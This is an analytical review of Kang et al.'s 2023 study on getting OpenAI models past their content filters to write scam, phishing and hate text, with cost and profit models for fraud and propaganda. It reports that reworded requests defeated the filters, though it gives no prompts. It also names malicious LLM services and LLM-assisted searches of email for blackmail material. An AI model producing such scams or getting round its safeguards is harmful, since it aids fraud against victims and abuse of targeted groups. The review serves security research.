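# Kang et al. (2023) on the cost of machine-written scams and hate text

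## What did Kang and his colleagues test, and what did they find?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that writes replies to written requests. Less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, asked whether the newest models gave criminals an economic reason to misuse them, and concluded that they did. They estimated that an LLM could write a personalised scam email for less than a human writer would cost, and concluded that users could get around companies' safeguards without much trouble.

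Daniel Kang was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Ion Stoica at the University of California, Berkeley. The other four, Xuechen Li, Carlos Guestrin, Matei Zaharia and Tatsunori Hashimoto, were at Stanford. Kang and colleagues posted the paper, *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, on the preprint server arXiv on 11 February 2023. Later that year it was an oral presentation at a workshop of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The final version, Kang, Li and colleagues (2024), came out in the proceedings of the IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops in May 2024. The abstract hardly changed, except that the first version said the cost was "likely lower" than that of human effort and the final one said it was 125 to 500 times lower.

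Kang and his colleagues took their reasoning from computer security, where people work to break a defence when they can profit from it. For criminals to profit from attacking an LLM, they have to be able to get the text out of it, the text has to be good enough to use, and it has to cost less than paying somebody to write it. The researchers tested the first two conditions by experiment and estimated the costs from wages and prices.

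### The models and their filters

Early LLMs continued whatever text they were given. The original GPT-3 of 2020 would continue an email from its opening lines, but if told to write one, it might produce more instructions instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI, the company that made GPT-3, addressed this problem. People compared the model's outputs, and OpenAI used their comparisons to train GPT-3 further towards the replies they preferred. Raters preferred the outputs of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

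Models with this extra training are called instruction-following models, and ChatGPT is the best known. Earlier research on machine-written disinformation and extremist text had used GPT-2 and the original GPT-3, which lacked this training. Kang and his colleagues thought the training mattered for crime because someone with no technical background could now get a usable text by asking for it.

An operator can also automate the requests. Companies sell access to their models through an API, a paid connection through which a program sends requests, so one person can order thousands of texts without typing any of them. Companies usually charge by the token, counting those in both the request and the reply. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, so a 150-word email is about 200 tokens.

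Every request passes through the company's computers, so the company can also check it, for example with a content filter that blocks harmful requests or replies. Kang and colleagues distinguished filters on what the user sends, filters on what the model returns, and training that makes the model answer a harmful request with something useless, typically a refusal. They picked OpenAI because it sold API access to some of the best models then available and had a reputation for strong defences. They tested those defences from the outside, as any customer would.

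### What got past the filters

The first experiment covered 25 scenarios, five for each of five kinds of abuse:

- hate speech, with a different target group in each scenario;
- conspiracy theories, among them stolen elections and vaccines that cause infertility;
- phishing, meaning deceptive messages meant to obtain personal or account information, such as a fake census or a fake charity;
- scams, which go straight for the victim's money, such as a lottery prize or a boss who urgently needs a gift card;
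- fake promotion of products such as diet aids and skin creams.

For each kind of scenario, Kang and his colleagues used one template and changed only the subject. They counted a scenario as passing if none of OpenAI's three checks stopped it.

Plain requests, with no attempt at evasion, got through in 13 of the 25 scenarios. These were all the scams, all the product promotion and three of the five phishing requests. None of the requests for hate speech or conspiracy theories got through. When Kang and his colleagues reworded the requests, nearly all of them got through, and each wording took fewer than ten attempts.

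OpenAI's filter did not look for fraud, which partly explains the scam result. *New and improved content moderation tooling*, OpenAI's announcement of the filter it offered to developers, lists sexual, hateful and violent content, and content that promotes self-harm, as the filter's targets. Kang and colleagues wrote that OpenAI possibly did not regard scams and fake product promotion as malicious uses. The list cannot fully explain the results, because conspiracy theories are not on it either and none of those passed. The model's own training probably stopped some of them. OpenAI has since added an "illicit" category to its filter, but still has none named for fraud.

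This matters more for the economics than the success of the rewording. In early 2023 scammers did not have to work to get past the filters, so the filters added nothing to the cost of a scam. Someone who wanted hate text did have to do that work, but ten attempts at a template is little effort when the template can then be reused for any number of messages.

Five scenarios per category is a small sample. If the scenarios were a random sample, five passes out of five would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true pass rate as low as 55%, and no passes out of five with a rate as high as 45%. The contrast between hate speech and scams is too wide to be an accident of sampling, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

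Kang and his colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI on 3 January 2023, and OpenAI replied on 9 January that it was aware of the issues. It then changed its systems so that many of the specific requests stopped working, although modified versions still produced malicious text. Kang and his colleagues did not publish their prompts and asked researchers who wanted to repeat the work to contact them.

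### How convincing the emails were

Kang and his colleagues then tested the quality of text from five models in two experiments. Three were instruction-following models from OpenAI: ChatGPT, text-davinci-003 (which OpenAI sold through its API), and the much smaller text-ada-001. The other two were davinci (the original GPT-3) and GPT2-XL (from 2019). In each experiment, every model wrote 50 texts, and three people separately scored each text on a five-point scale.

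In the first experiment, Kang and colleagues drew five frauds at random from the US government's list of common scams: fake concert tickets, fake COVID-19 relief funds, an investment, a gift card for an adviser and a lottery win. The model wrote an opening email for each. The researchers replied as a sceptical recipient, following federal advice on how to avoid fraud, and the model had to answer their objections. The labellers scored the model's two emails separately for how convincing they were and whether they made logical sense.

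The second experiment tested personalisation. Every email was an investment scam addressed to an invented person with a particular gender, age range and misfortune. The misfortunes were a need to pay bail, a sudden medical debt, college debt, a car accident and a death in the family. Labellers scored how personal, convincing, consistent and fluent each email was.

The table shows the mean scores most relevant to fraud, as Kang and his colleagues reported them. The standard errors are between 0.10 and 0.14.

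| Model | Opening email: convincing | Answer to the sceptic: convincing | Tailored email: personalised | Tailored email: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.26 | 4.10 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.31 | 4.09 | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| text-ada-001 | 2.26 | 1.97 | 2.40 | 2.28 |
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 1.66 | 1.78 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.94 | 1.64 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

ChatGPT scored 4.42 for how convincing its opening emails were, compared with 1.66 for the original GPT-3, and 4.26 for personalisation, compared with 2.04. Both gaps exceed two points on a five-point scale and the errors are small, so there is little doubt that the models had improved between generations. Kang and colleagues attributed the improvement to both model size and instruction following. The scores fit that explanation, because text-ada-001, a small model with instruction training, scored near the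 bottom, and davinci, a large model without that training, did no better.

Some of davinci's low score may come from how Kang and colleagues prompted it. A model that only continues text does badly when given an instruction alone and better when the prompt includes a few examples of what is wanted. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters preferred the retrained model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3 had first received some examples. Kang and colleagues made only minor changes to their prompts from model to model. A criminal who added old scam emails to the prompt could perhaps have got a higher score than 1.66 from davinci, and the real advance would then be partly that criminals no longer need to supply examples.

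ChatGPT's answers to the sceptic scored as well as its opening messages, which is arguably the most important result. Many frauds need an exchange of messages, and a template written in advance cannot respond to a particular victim's doubts. Within weeks, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed this part of the paper in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They judged that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from LLMs in fraud and disinformation, ahead of any fall in the cost of producing messages.

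Adding personal details did not visibly make the emails more convincing. ChatGPT's tailored emails scored 4.10 for convincingness, compared with 4.42 for its untailored ones, and text-davinci-003's score dropped further, from 4.31 to 3.63. But the two experiments used different scams, so they give no direct evidence of whether tailoring helps or hurts.

All five models are now obsolete. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set 4 January 2024 as the retirement date for davinci, text-ada-001 and text-davinci-003, so three of the five were retired before the final version of the paper came out. ChatGPT kept its name but has since run on newer and far stronger models.

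### What the experiments left out

The economic argument compares the cost of a machine-written email with that of a human-written one, which is fair only if the two are about equally good. Kang and his colleagues didn't have their labellers score any human-written emails. ChatGPT's mean score of 4.42 was far above those of older models, but the study doesn't show how its emails compare with those of a practised fraudster, or of the careless ones who send most of the scam mail that people delete.

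Later research has filled some of this gap for newer models. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants judged LLM-written emails and another judged real phishing emails from an archive. The LLM-written emails averaged higher for realism, 4.17 against 3.77. This lead is much smaller than ChatGPT's over GPT-3, which suggests how much stronger the choice of comparison made the 2023 result look.

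Kang's labellers had no money at stake and no crowded inbox to get through, so their ratings don't measure how often real scams would succeed. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), whose participants knew they were scoring simulated phishing messages, likewise disclaims any estimate of how often real phishing would succeed.

Studies that count clicks come closer, but their results differ on how machines compare with people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested spear phishing (phishing aimed at one named person). Fully automated emails drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same rate as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. With 101 participants spread over four groups, however, the study could have missed a sizeable difference between machines and experts in either direction.

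In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) studied 7,741 people at a university and found that they clicked far more often on emails personalised by a human than on those personalised by LLMs. Emails that a researcher personalised by hand got clicks from 24.2% of recipients, compared with 10.0% for the LLMs' emails and about 4% for generic ones. The 24.2% comes from 24 clicks on 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the LLMs' rate. The researcher was a phishing specialist who spent seven minutes on each email. The team chose small open models to represent an attacker who avoids commercial services, and regards their result as a lower bound.

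Neither study shows how ChatGPT would have done in January 2023, but together they make it unsafe to assume that a cheap machine-written email was worth as much to a criminal as the human-written one it replaced.

The larger omission is hate text, which the abstract names alongside scams as content that a model can produce economically, but which appears in only one experiment, the filter test. Nobody rated whether it would persuade or frighten anyone. The cost estimate doesn't cover it either, because Kang and his colleagues calculated the machine's price per text from the average length of the tailored scam emails, and the human price from call-centre wages and the pay of people who write summaries. They acknowledged that some abusers, such as governments that flood a discussion to bury it, are not after money. The paper therefore gives evidence that the filters of early 2023 were weak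 against hate text, but its claim about the cost of hate campaigns is extrapolated from fraud.

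## How much cheaper was machine-written text, and does the estimate hold?

In February 2023 Kang and colleagues estimated that a personalised scam email cost $0.10 to $0.45 when a person wrote it and $0.0064 to $0.016 when an LLM did, which makes the LLM about 6 to 70 times cheaper. LLM prices have since fallen, which settles most of the doubts about the LLM's cost. The human cost is less certain, because it is based on a call-centre wage and a guess at writing time, and because many scammers don't write each email from scratch.

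### The cost of a human-written email

Kang and colleagues had no wage data for scam writers, so they used call-centre wages instead. The lowest hourly wage they found, in a 2007 international study, was $1.24, which they raised by about 45% for inflation, to $1.80. The median call lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, or an eighteenth of an hour, so they used the wage for one call, $0.10, as the cost of one email.

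The length of a phone call is a poor guide to how long an email takes to write. The emails in the paper's machine estimate are about 240 words each. Writing one in 3 minutes and 20 seconds would require 72 words a minute, which is faster than most people can type, let alone compose. So $0.10 is probably too low for an email written from scratch. It also covers only wages, not premises, equipment or supervision.

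Kang and colleagues checked the figure against what people were paid to write summaries. In an earlier study that Hashimoto co-wrote, people took about 15 minutes to write a 50-word summary and earned $16 an hour, so each summary cost $4. Kang and colleagues assumed that spammers pay 5 to 10 times less for labour, which lowered the cost to between $0.40 and $0.80. They also assumed that emails are quicker to write than summaries, so they lowered the estimate again, to between $0.15 and $0.45.

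This check adds little because the two discounts together divide the original $4 by between 9 and 27, and Kang and colleagues gave no measurement for either. The final range also happens to equal the cost of 5 to 15 minutes' work at the call-centre wage of $1.80 an hour, so it is equivalent to using that wage with a longer writing time.

The longer time is more realistic, though. The phishing specialist in Czybik and colleagues' field study spent seven minutes on each personalised email, which would cost $0.21 at $1.80 an hour. A specialist would charge far more than $1.80 an hour. The wage matters as much as the time. At $16 an hour, even 3 minutes and 20 seconds of work costs $0.89.

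### The cost of a machine-written email

OpenAI had not yet set an API price for ChatGPT, the model that scored best in the experiments, so Kang and colleagues instead used two estimates of marginal cost (the cost of one more email once everything is set up).

One substitute was the price of text-davinci-003, $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. Kang and colleagues took the average length of the tailored scam emails, assumed four characters per token, and got $0.0064 per email. The other was an outside estimate of ChatGPT's running cost by Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. They took his figure as $0.0003 per token and got $0.016 per email.

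These two costs can't be for the same email. Dividing each by its price per token gives 320 tokens (about 240 words) for the $0.0064 email and 53 tokens (about 40 words) for the $0.016 one. Forty words is too short, since a ticket-scam email by ChatGPT that Kang and colleagues printed in the preprint has about 165. For a 320-token email, Goldstein's figure as they used it gives $0.096, almost exactly the $0.10 they estimated for a human.

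The unit is also wrong, because Goldstein's estimate, posted on Twitter in December 2022, was $0.0003 per word. At that rate, a 240-word email would cost about $0.072, still close to the lower human figure. On this evidence, the preprint's more cautious machine estimate should have been four to six times higher, and the saving over a $0.10 email would have been small.

Goldstein estimated what OpenAI spent on a query, rather than the price a scammer would pay. Goldstein's figure was about 1 cent for a typical query, while SemiAnalysis' *The Inference Cost of Search Disruption* put it at 0.36 cents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given a figure of "single-digit cents per chat", but a chat can contain many messages. The price of text-davinci-003 was a better guide to a scammer's costs because any customer could buy text at that price, and the model's scam emails scored nearly as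 well as ChatGPT's.

The $0.0064 estimate may still be somewhat low, because it seems to leave out the cost of the request, which for a personalised email has to describe the target. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* used people's Instagram posts to tailor emails, and its requests to GPT-4 averaged 553 tokens and the replies 208. At text-davinci-003's price, those 761 tokens would have cost $0.015.

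### From 6 times cheaper to 500 times

The preprint gives no ratio, but by its figures a human-written email cost about 6 to 70 times as much as a machine-written one. The low end compares $0.10 with $0.016, and the high end compares $0.45 with $0.0064. Kang and colleagues cautiously called machine-written text "potentially cheaper" and thought personalised fraud with LLMs was likely to become economically viable "in the near future".

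The preprint's figures do not produce the 125- to 500-fold cost difference given in the abstract of the 2024 version. If a machine-written email costs $0.0064, a human-written one would have to cost $0.80 to $3.20 to match that range. Even the low end is well above the preprint's highest estimate for a human-written email, $0.45.

Kang and colleagues made no cost estimate for hate text, but research on propaganda provides some evidence. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) cites a 2014 news report on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that paid people to post online. The report suggests that managers expected staff who ran Twitter accounts to post about 5 or 6 tweets an hour. At $1.80 an hour, that is $0.29 to $0.36 per tweet, whereas 70 tokens of text-davinci-003, enough for a 280-character tweet, cost $0.0014.

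That would make the machine more than 200 times cheaper, a bigger gap than for emails. The figure is rough because the wage comes from call centres and the staff presumably did more than write during their hour. But it suggests that extending the cost claim from scams to short hateful posts was reasonable, at least for the writing itself.

### What falling prices changed

On 1 March 2023, 18 days after the preprint appeared, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Customers paid a tenth of davinci's price for it, according to xcorr's blog post *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2023). That made the price $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, or $0.00064 for a 320-token email.

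The table compares this and the other machine estimates with the low and high ends of the human cost range. All figures except the costs reported in the two papers are recalculations, with the human cost kept at its 2023 level.

| Basis for the machine's cost | Cost per email | Times cheaper than a $0.10 human email | Times cheaper than a $0.45 human email |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003's price, February 2023 | $0.0064 | 16 | 70 |
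| Outside estimate, as Kang and colleagues applied it | $0.016 | 6 | 28 |
| Outside estimate per token, for a 320-token email | $0.096 | 1.04 | 5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo's price, March 2023 | $0.00064 | 156 | 703 |
| *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, as reported | $0.002 to $0.004 | 25 to 50 | 113 to 225 |
| *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, from its token counts and quoted prices | $0.012 | 8 | 38 |

By the time the 2024 version came out, it was plausible that machine-written text of ChatGPT's quality was hundreds of times cheaper than human-written text, although the preprint didn't support that estimate.

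The table's last two rows give different costs for the same study. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports a cost of $0.002 to $0.004 per email and says that even its most expensive setting stayed under one cent. It gives $10 per million tokens for requests and $30 per million tokens for replies as an example of current prices. At those prices, GPT-4's average request cost $0.0055 and its average reply $0.0062, or about $0.012 together. That is about three times the top of the reported range, so the range should be treated with some caution.

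The $0.012 is also higher than the $0.0064 of 2023, partly because it includes a long request and partly because prices for the best models have not fallen as those for older models have. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged 30 times as much for the model's output as for gpt-3.5-turbo's. A scammer satisfied with the quality that Kang and colleagues tested can buy it for much less than in February 2023, but one who always wants the strongest model may save nothing.

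With either choice, machine-written text still costs far less than human-written text. A 320-token email would cost $0.10 only if a company charged over $300 per million tokens. Even with the long requests in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, that price would have to be about $130 per million, compared with $20 for text-davinci-003 and $2 for gpt-3.5-turbo. When Kang and colleagues posted the preprint, it was reasonable to worry that ChatGPT might cost almost as much as a human writer, but that worry was out of date within three weeks.

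Kang and colleagues also expected openly available models to push costs down. Someone who runs such a model pays for hardware and electricity but not for each token. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* tested two of these models. Gemma-7B took about 1.9 seconds to write an email and Llama 3.3 took nearly 17. Even Llama would therefore write about 215 emails an hour, compared with 18 for the imagined call-centre worker. However, the study counted only 60% of Gemma's emails and 67% of Llama's as successful, compared with 94% of GPT-4's.

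These ratios don't measure profit. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but profit also depends on how many people fall for the emails and how much they lose.

### Scammers who reuse their text

A more basic weakness, which cheaper tokens don't fix, is that Kang and colleagues compare the LLM with a person who writes every email from scratch. Many scams don't involve such a person. According to *Victim as a Service* (2025), tech-support and account-recovery scammers already use automated lures and have on-call staff take over when someone responds.

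Once someone has written a template, reusing it adds almost no writing cost, so an LLM is more expensive than a template. A million different emails would have cost $6,400 from text-davinci-003 and $640 from gpt-3.5-turbo. These sums are small, but a scammer has reason to pay them only if varied or personal emails bring in more money than copies of one email.

The comparison works better for spear phishing, where someone has to research the target and tailor the message, and for follow-up replies to victims who respond, because people now do that work for hourly pay. A three-minute phone call is also a better stand-in for a short exchange with a victim than for a single email, although staff can paste in stock answers there too.

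### Failed outputs, checking and set-up

Kang and colleagues' machine estimate assumes that every text is fit to send and that nobody reads it first. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* includes the cost of reviewing a model's output. The same idea applies to scams. Suppose that an LLM charges *c* for a text, that a person's time to check it costs *r*, and that the operator can use a share *p* of the texts after at most a light edit (the usable-output rate). Then each usable text costs

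(*c* + *r*) / *p*

Failed outputs alone make little difference. If the operator can use 60% of the texts and software discards the rest for free, each usable text costs two-thirds more. The cost of an email rises from $0.0064 to $0.011, still about one-ninth of the lower human estimate.

Checking the emails affects the estimate much more. Reading a 240-word email takes about a minute, which costs $0.03 at $1.80 an hour, nearly five times the cost of generating it with text-davinci-003. If every email is checked and all are usable, each costs $0.036, and a human-written email at $0.10 costs less than three times as much. If only 60% are usable, the cost per usable email rises to $0.061, and the human-written email costs only 1.6 times as much.

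Lower token prices make little difference if an operator reads every email. Reading costs $0.03 per email, so even with a free LLM, machine-written emails would be at most about 3 times cheaper than human-written ones at $0.10 each, or 15 times cheaper than those at $0.45. The ratio can reach the hundreds only if people check few or none of the emails.

The operator pays for set-up only once, however many emails follow. If a worker paid $16 an hour took one hour to find a working request and connect it to the API, set-up would add $0.016 per email to a run of 1,000, more than the text itself cost. Over 100,000 emails, it would add $0.00016 per email.

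Large campaigns can also reduce the cost of checking by reading only a sample of the emails. An operator who reads one email in a hundred spends $0.0003 per email on checking and keeps nearly all of the saving, but sends out some bad emails. That risk is small for a mass-mailed lottery scam and larger for a message to a company's finance director, where a single mistake can give the fraud away.

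## When does cheaper text make a scam or a hate campaign worthwhile?

Cheaper text helps a scammer most when it replaces paid staff who talk to victims, because the cost of those conversations determines which victims are worth pursuing. It makes less difference to propaganda and hate campaigns, where reviewing the posts and running the accounts that spread them can cost more than writing them.

### A scammer's profit per message

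Suppose that a share *q* of the people who receive a first message reply to it, that a share *s* of those repliers eventually pay, and that each payer loses *T* dollars. Conversing with one replier costs the scammer *k*, and writing and delivering one first message costs *m*. The average profit per message is then

*q* × (*s* × *T* − *k*) − *m*

Kang and colleagues estimated only the writing part of *m*, which can matter a great deal when few people reply. If one person in 1,000 replies, the scammer needs 1,000 opening emails for each reply. By Kang and colleagues' estimates, writing them individually would cost at least $100 by hand and $6.40 with text-davinci-003, whereas reusing a template would cost almost nothing.

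The part in brackets is the average profit from a person who replies. If it is negative, the scam loses money even when the opening emails are free.

### Why scammers looked for the most gullible

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argued that a far-fetched story saves the scammer money. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long exchange that somebody has to conduct by hand. Most people who reply to a plausible email will see through the scam later, after the scammer has spent hours on them, whereas an absurd email puts them off at the start. Herley used this to explain why 51% of the scam emails in an online catalogue mentioned Nigeria and another 34% named a different West African country, although many people associate such stories with fraud.

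In the formula, the absurd story lowers *q* and raises *s*. Herley thought that a more believable email would attract more replies and more eventual payers, but earn less profit. Pursuing every replier is profitable only if *s* is greater than *k*/*T*. If 1% of repliers would pay, each payer must bring in more than 100 times the cost of a conversation.

Herley had no data on which emails made money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls this perhaps the weakest point in the argument, since beginners may send most of the Nigerian emails and earn little from them. This is a fair objection to Herley's explanation of why the emails mention Nigeria, but it doesn't affect the condition on *s*, which is simple arithmetic.

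### When an LLM does the talking

As a hypothetical example, suppose that each victim who pays loses $1,000 and that a conversation with one person who replies costs $20 in staff time, or about 11 hours at the call-centre wage of $1.80 an hour. An LLM conducts the same conversation for $0.20. At $2 per million tokens, that buys 100,000 tokens, which is enough for 20 replies of 240 words to someone who writes short messages, even if the program resends the whole exchange each time.

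| Repliers | Share who pay | Profit per replier with staff | Profit per replier with an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible | 5% | $30 | $49.80 |
| Sceptical | 0.5% | −$15 | $4.80 |

A scammer who uses staff loses $15 on each sceptical replier and does better to deter such people with an absurd opening email. Using an LLM instead makes the same people profitable. The scammer then breaks even if only one in 5,000 repliers pays, compared with one in 50 with staff, so an absurd email drives away paying victims and saves very little.

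The table's figures are for an LLM that persuades as many people as the staff do. With sceptical repliers, the LLM would break even if it persuaded only 4% as many people as the staff. With gullible repliers, it would have to persuade at least 60% as many to match the staff's profit. A scammer with capable staff and plenty of gullible repliers might therefore have the staff answer those repliers and the LLM answer everyone else.

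The cost of the opening message still affects whether a scam is profitable. If one sceptical person in 1,000 replies, a profit of $4.80 per replier is only $0.0048 per message sent. Writing each email individually with text-davinci-003, at $0.0064, would turn that profit into a loss, while using gpt-3.5-turbo, at $0.00064, would leave most of it.

Judging by Herley's own figures, such a change could expose many more people to scams. Herley assumed that scammers can roughly rank people by how likely they are to pay and work down the list until further attempts cost more than they earn. In one example, 1% of people would pay, and scammers gain nine times as much from a success as they lose on a failure. They then profit most by pursuing 34% of the people who would pay and 1.3% of those who wouldn't. If they gained 99 times as much from a success as they lost on a failure, the same ranking would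 lead them to pursue 82% of the first group and 18% of the second.

Cheaper conversations also make a scammer less likely to run out of money before the first success. Herley considered a scammer who spends $20 per attempt, succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average and starts with $10,000. The money runs out before the first success 60% of the time. At $0.20 per attempt, the same $10,000 would pay for 50,000 attempts, making at least one success practically certain. But rivals can buy the same LLM, and *s* will fall if many scammers pursue the same people.

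### Finding something worth extorting

LLMs may also raise *T*, the amount each victim loses. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that criminals have had to choose between simple attacks on millions of people and careful attacks on a few. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, makes the same demand of everyone because studying each victim's files by hand would cost too much. An LLM could read the files and find whatever that person would pay most to keep private.

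They tested the idea on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. Without further help, it correctly identified an employee who was having an affair with a colleague.

Processing all the emails that way would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. A blackmailer would have had to break into the computers and then recover the whole sum from very few secrets. Carlini and colleagues accepted that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expected prices to fall. They noted that GPT-4o mini cost less than a hundredth of what GPT-4 had cost at launch and was better at finding passwords in the same emails. A similar fall would cut the cost of the search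 to tens of cents per employee.

### Delivery, money and access

A cheap message still has to reach its target. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that email providers check a message's sender, links and attachments as well as its wording. They therefore thought that varying the text would help phishing emails get through only slightly, if at all. Their argument is weaker for scams that open with a friendly question and no link, although providers can still detect those from the sender's record.

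Spam filtering can undo much of what an LLM saves. If a filter stops nine in ten of the messages to the sceptical group, expected profit falls from $0.0048 to $0.00048 per message sent, which is less than the $0.00064 it costs to generate a new email with gpt-3.5-turbo.

Getting hold of the money is another obstacle. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that banks can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits how much thieves can earn from stolen passwords. An LLM might help write the recruitment messages, but it doesn't stop a bank from reversing a payment.

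Criminals can avoid the safeguards on ordinary LLMs by buying access to services that advertise having none. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 that were on sale in 2023. Eight charged monthly subscriptions of about $65 to $199. FreedomGPT charged $10 for 100 messages. That is 10 cents per message, the same as Kang and colleagues' lower estimate for a human-written email. DarkGPT charged less than 2 cents per message.

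Some of these services were resold versions of ordinary models. BadGPT and XXXGPT, for example, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Others were apparently scams, since Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. WormGPT still took in more than $28,000 in two months.

Prices have since fallen. Techzine's *Malicious LLMs lower the threshold for cybercrime*, which reports research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts a successor called WormGPT 4 at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. A rival, KawaiiGPT, is free. A month of WormGPT 4 costs as much as 500 human-written emails at 10 cents each, so if the subscription doesn't limit the number of messages, the price is no longer much of a barrier to a working scammer.

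### What propaganda costs to write and review

The closest estimate for hate text comes from research on propaganda. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Micah Musser of Georgetown University used job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations to estimate what a short social media post costs. Writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with a mean of $0.44. A machine-written post cost $0.0006 to $0.024.

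Musser thought that most campaigns would still have a person approve each post. With that review included, the machine is cheaper when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

The symbols mean:

- *w*: the worker's hourly wage
- *L*: the number of posts a worker can write in an hour
- *α*: how many times faster a worker can request and review a machine-written post than write one
- *IC*: the inference cost, which is what it costs to run the model for one post
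- *p*: the usable-output rate

The left-hand side is the earlier formula for the cost of a usable text, with *w*/(*αL*) as the cost of a person's check. The right-hand side is the cost of a human-written post.

Suppose a worker earns $3 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs $0.20. The model costs $0.01 per post, a twentieth as much. If the worker reviews posts five times faster than writing them, each review costs $0.04, and a reviewed post costs $0.05. If only half the posts are usable, each usable one costs $0.10, half as much as a post the worker writes.

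Wages account for $0.08 of that $0.10, so token prices matter as little here as they do for scam emails that someone reads before sending. Better posts or faster review would save the campaign more than cheaper tokens would. In this example, raising the share of usable posts from 50% to 75% would cut the cost to less than $0.07.

Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values for the wage, writing speed, reviewing speed and model cost. On average, using a model became cheaper than using only human writers once a quarter of its posts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. A highly reliable model could cut costs by up to 70%. Over a campaign of 10 million posts, a model with 75% usable output would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

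Most of the uncertainty about the 25% threshold comes from *α*. Musser had no measurements from propagandists, so he took a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who used AI to write code. A one-line insult is presumably quicker than code both to review and to write, so it is hard to say whether the range is too high or too low for hate text.

Some operators skip the review. Musser noted that networks of Twitter accounts had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which a reviewer would surely have caught. An operator who only wants to drown out other people's posts can tolerate such mistakes and keep nearly all of the saving on writing.

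Musser also estimated how much misuse an AI company would have to detect to deter propagandists by closing their accounts. If the propagandists' only alternative were human writers, the company would have to detect about 4% of all outputs from a model whose outputs were usable 75% of the time. But if a freely downloadable model produced usable outputs 70% of the time, propagandists could switch to it, and monitoring would add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign.

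### How far cheap posts spread

Many people who post hate want to frighten a group, drive it out of a discussion or turn others against it. They have no *T* to set against their costs. They care about how many people they can reach with a given amount of money and effort, which depends on accounts, followers and moderation as well as on writing.

Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument about disinformation in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that getting a false story into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI does not lower the cost of distribution. Their example was a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in 2023. The image was crude, but the account that posted it had a blue tick that made it look like a news organisation, and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers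 shared it.

Musser agreed that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. If a campaign spends $0.20 on writing each post and $0.80 on spreading it, halving the writing cost lowers the total by only 10%.

However, better text can make distribution cheaper. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues pointed out in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns* that propagandists often copy and paste the same text, which helps investigators find them. An LLM can write a new version for every account and adapt it to each audience. In a field study by Czybik and colleagues, emails personalised by LLMs drew more clicks than generic ones. This supports the idea that personalisation helps once a message has arrived, but it doesn't show that varied text gets past more filters.

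Recommendation algorithms are a bigger problem for the distribution argument. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves observed that on platforms such as TikTok, a post's reach depends on its content rather than on who made it. Someone with few followers can post many cheap videos there and let the platform spread the few that catch on. Columbia IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) likewise describes opportunities for distribution growing while the cost of production collapsed.

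### Pages that earn money from hate

Recent investigations have found people making money this way. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who ran a Facebook page called Britain Today. He told reporters that the page earned him about $1,500 a month through a Meta programme that pays for advertising and popular posts. One AI-generated video showing the British prime minister praising "crazy violent Muslim immigrants" got about 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram.

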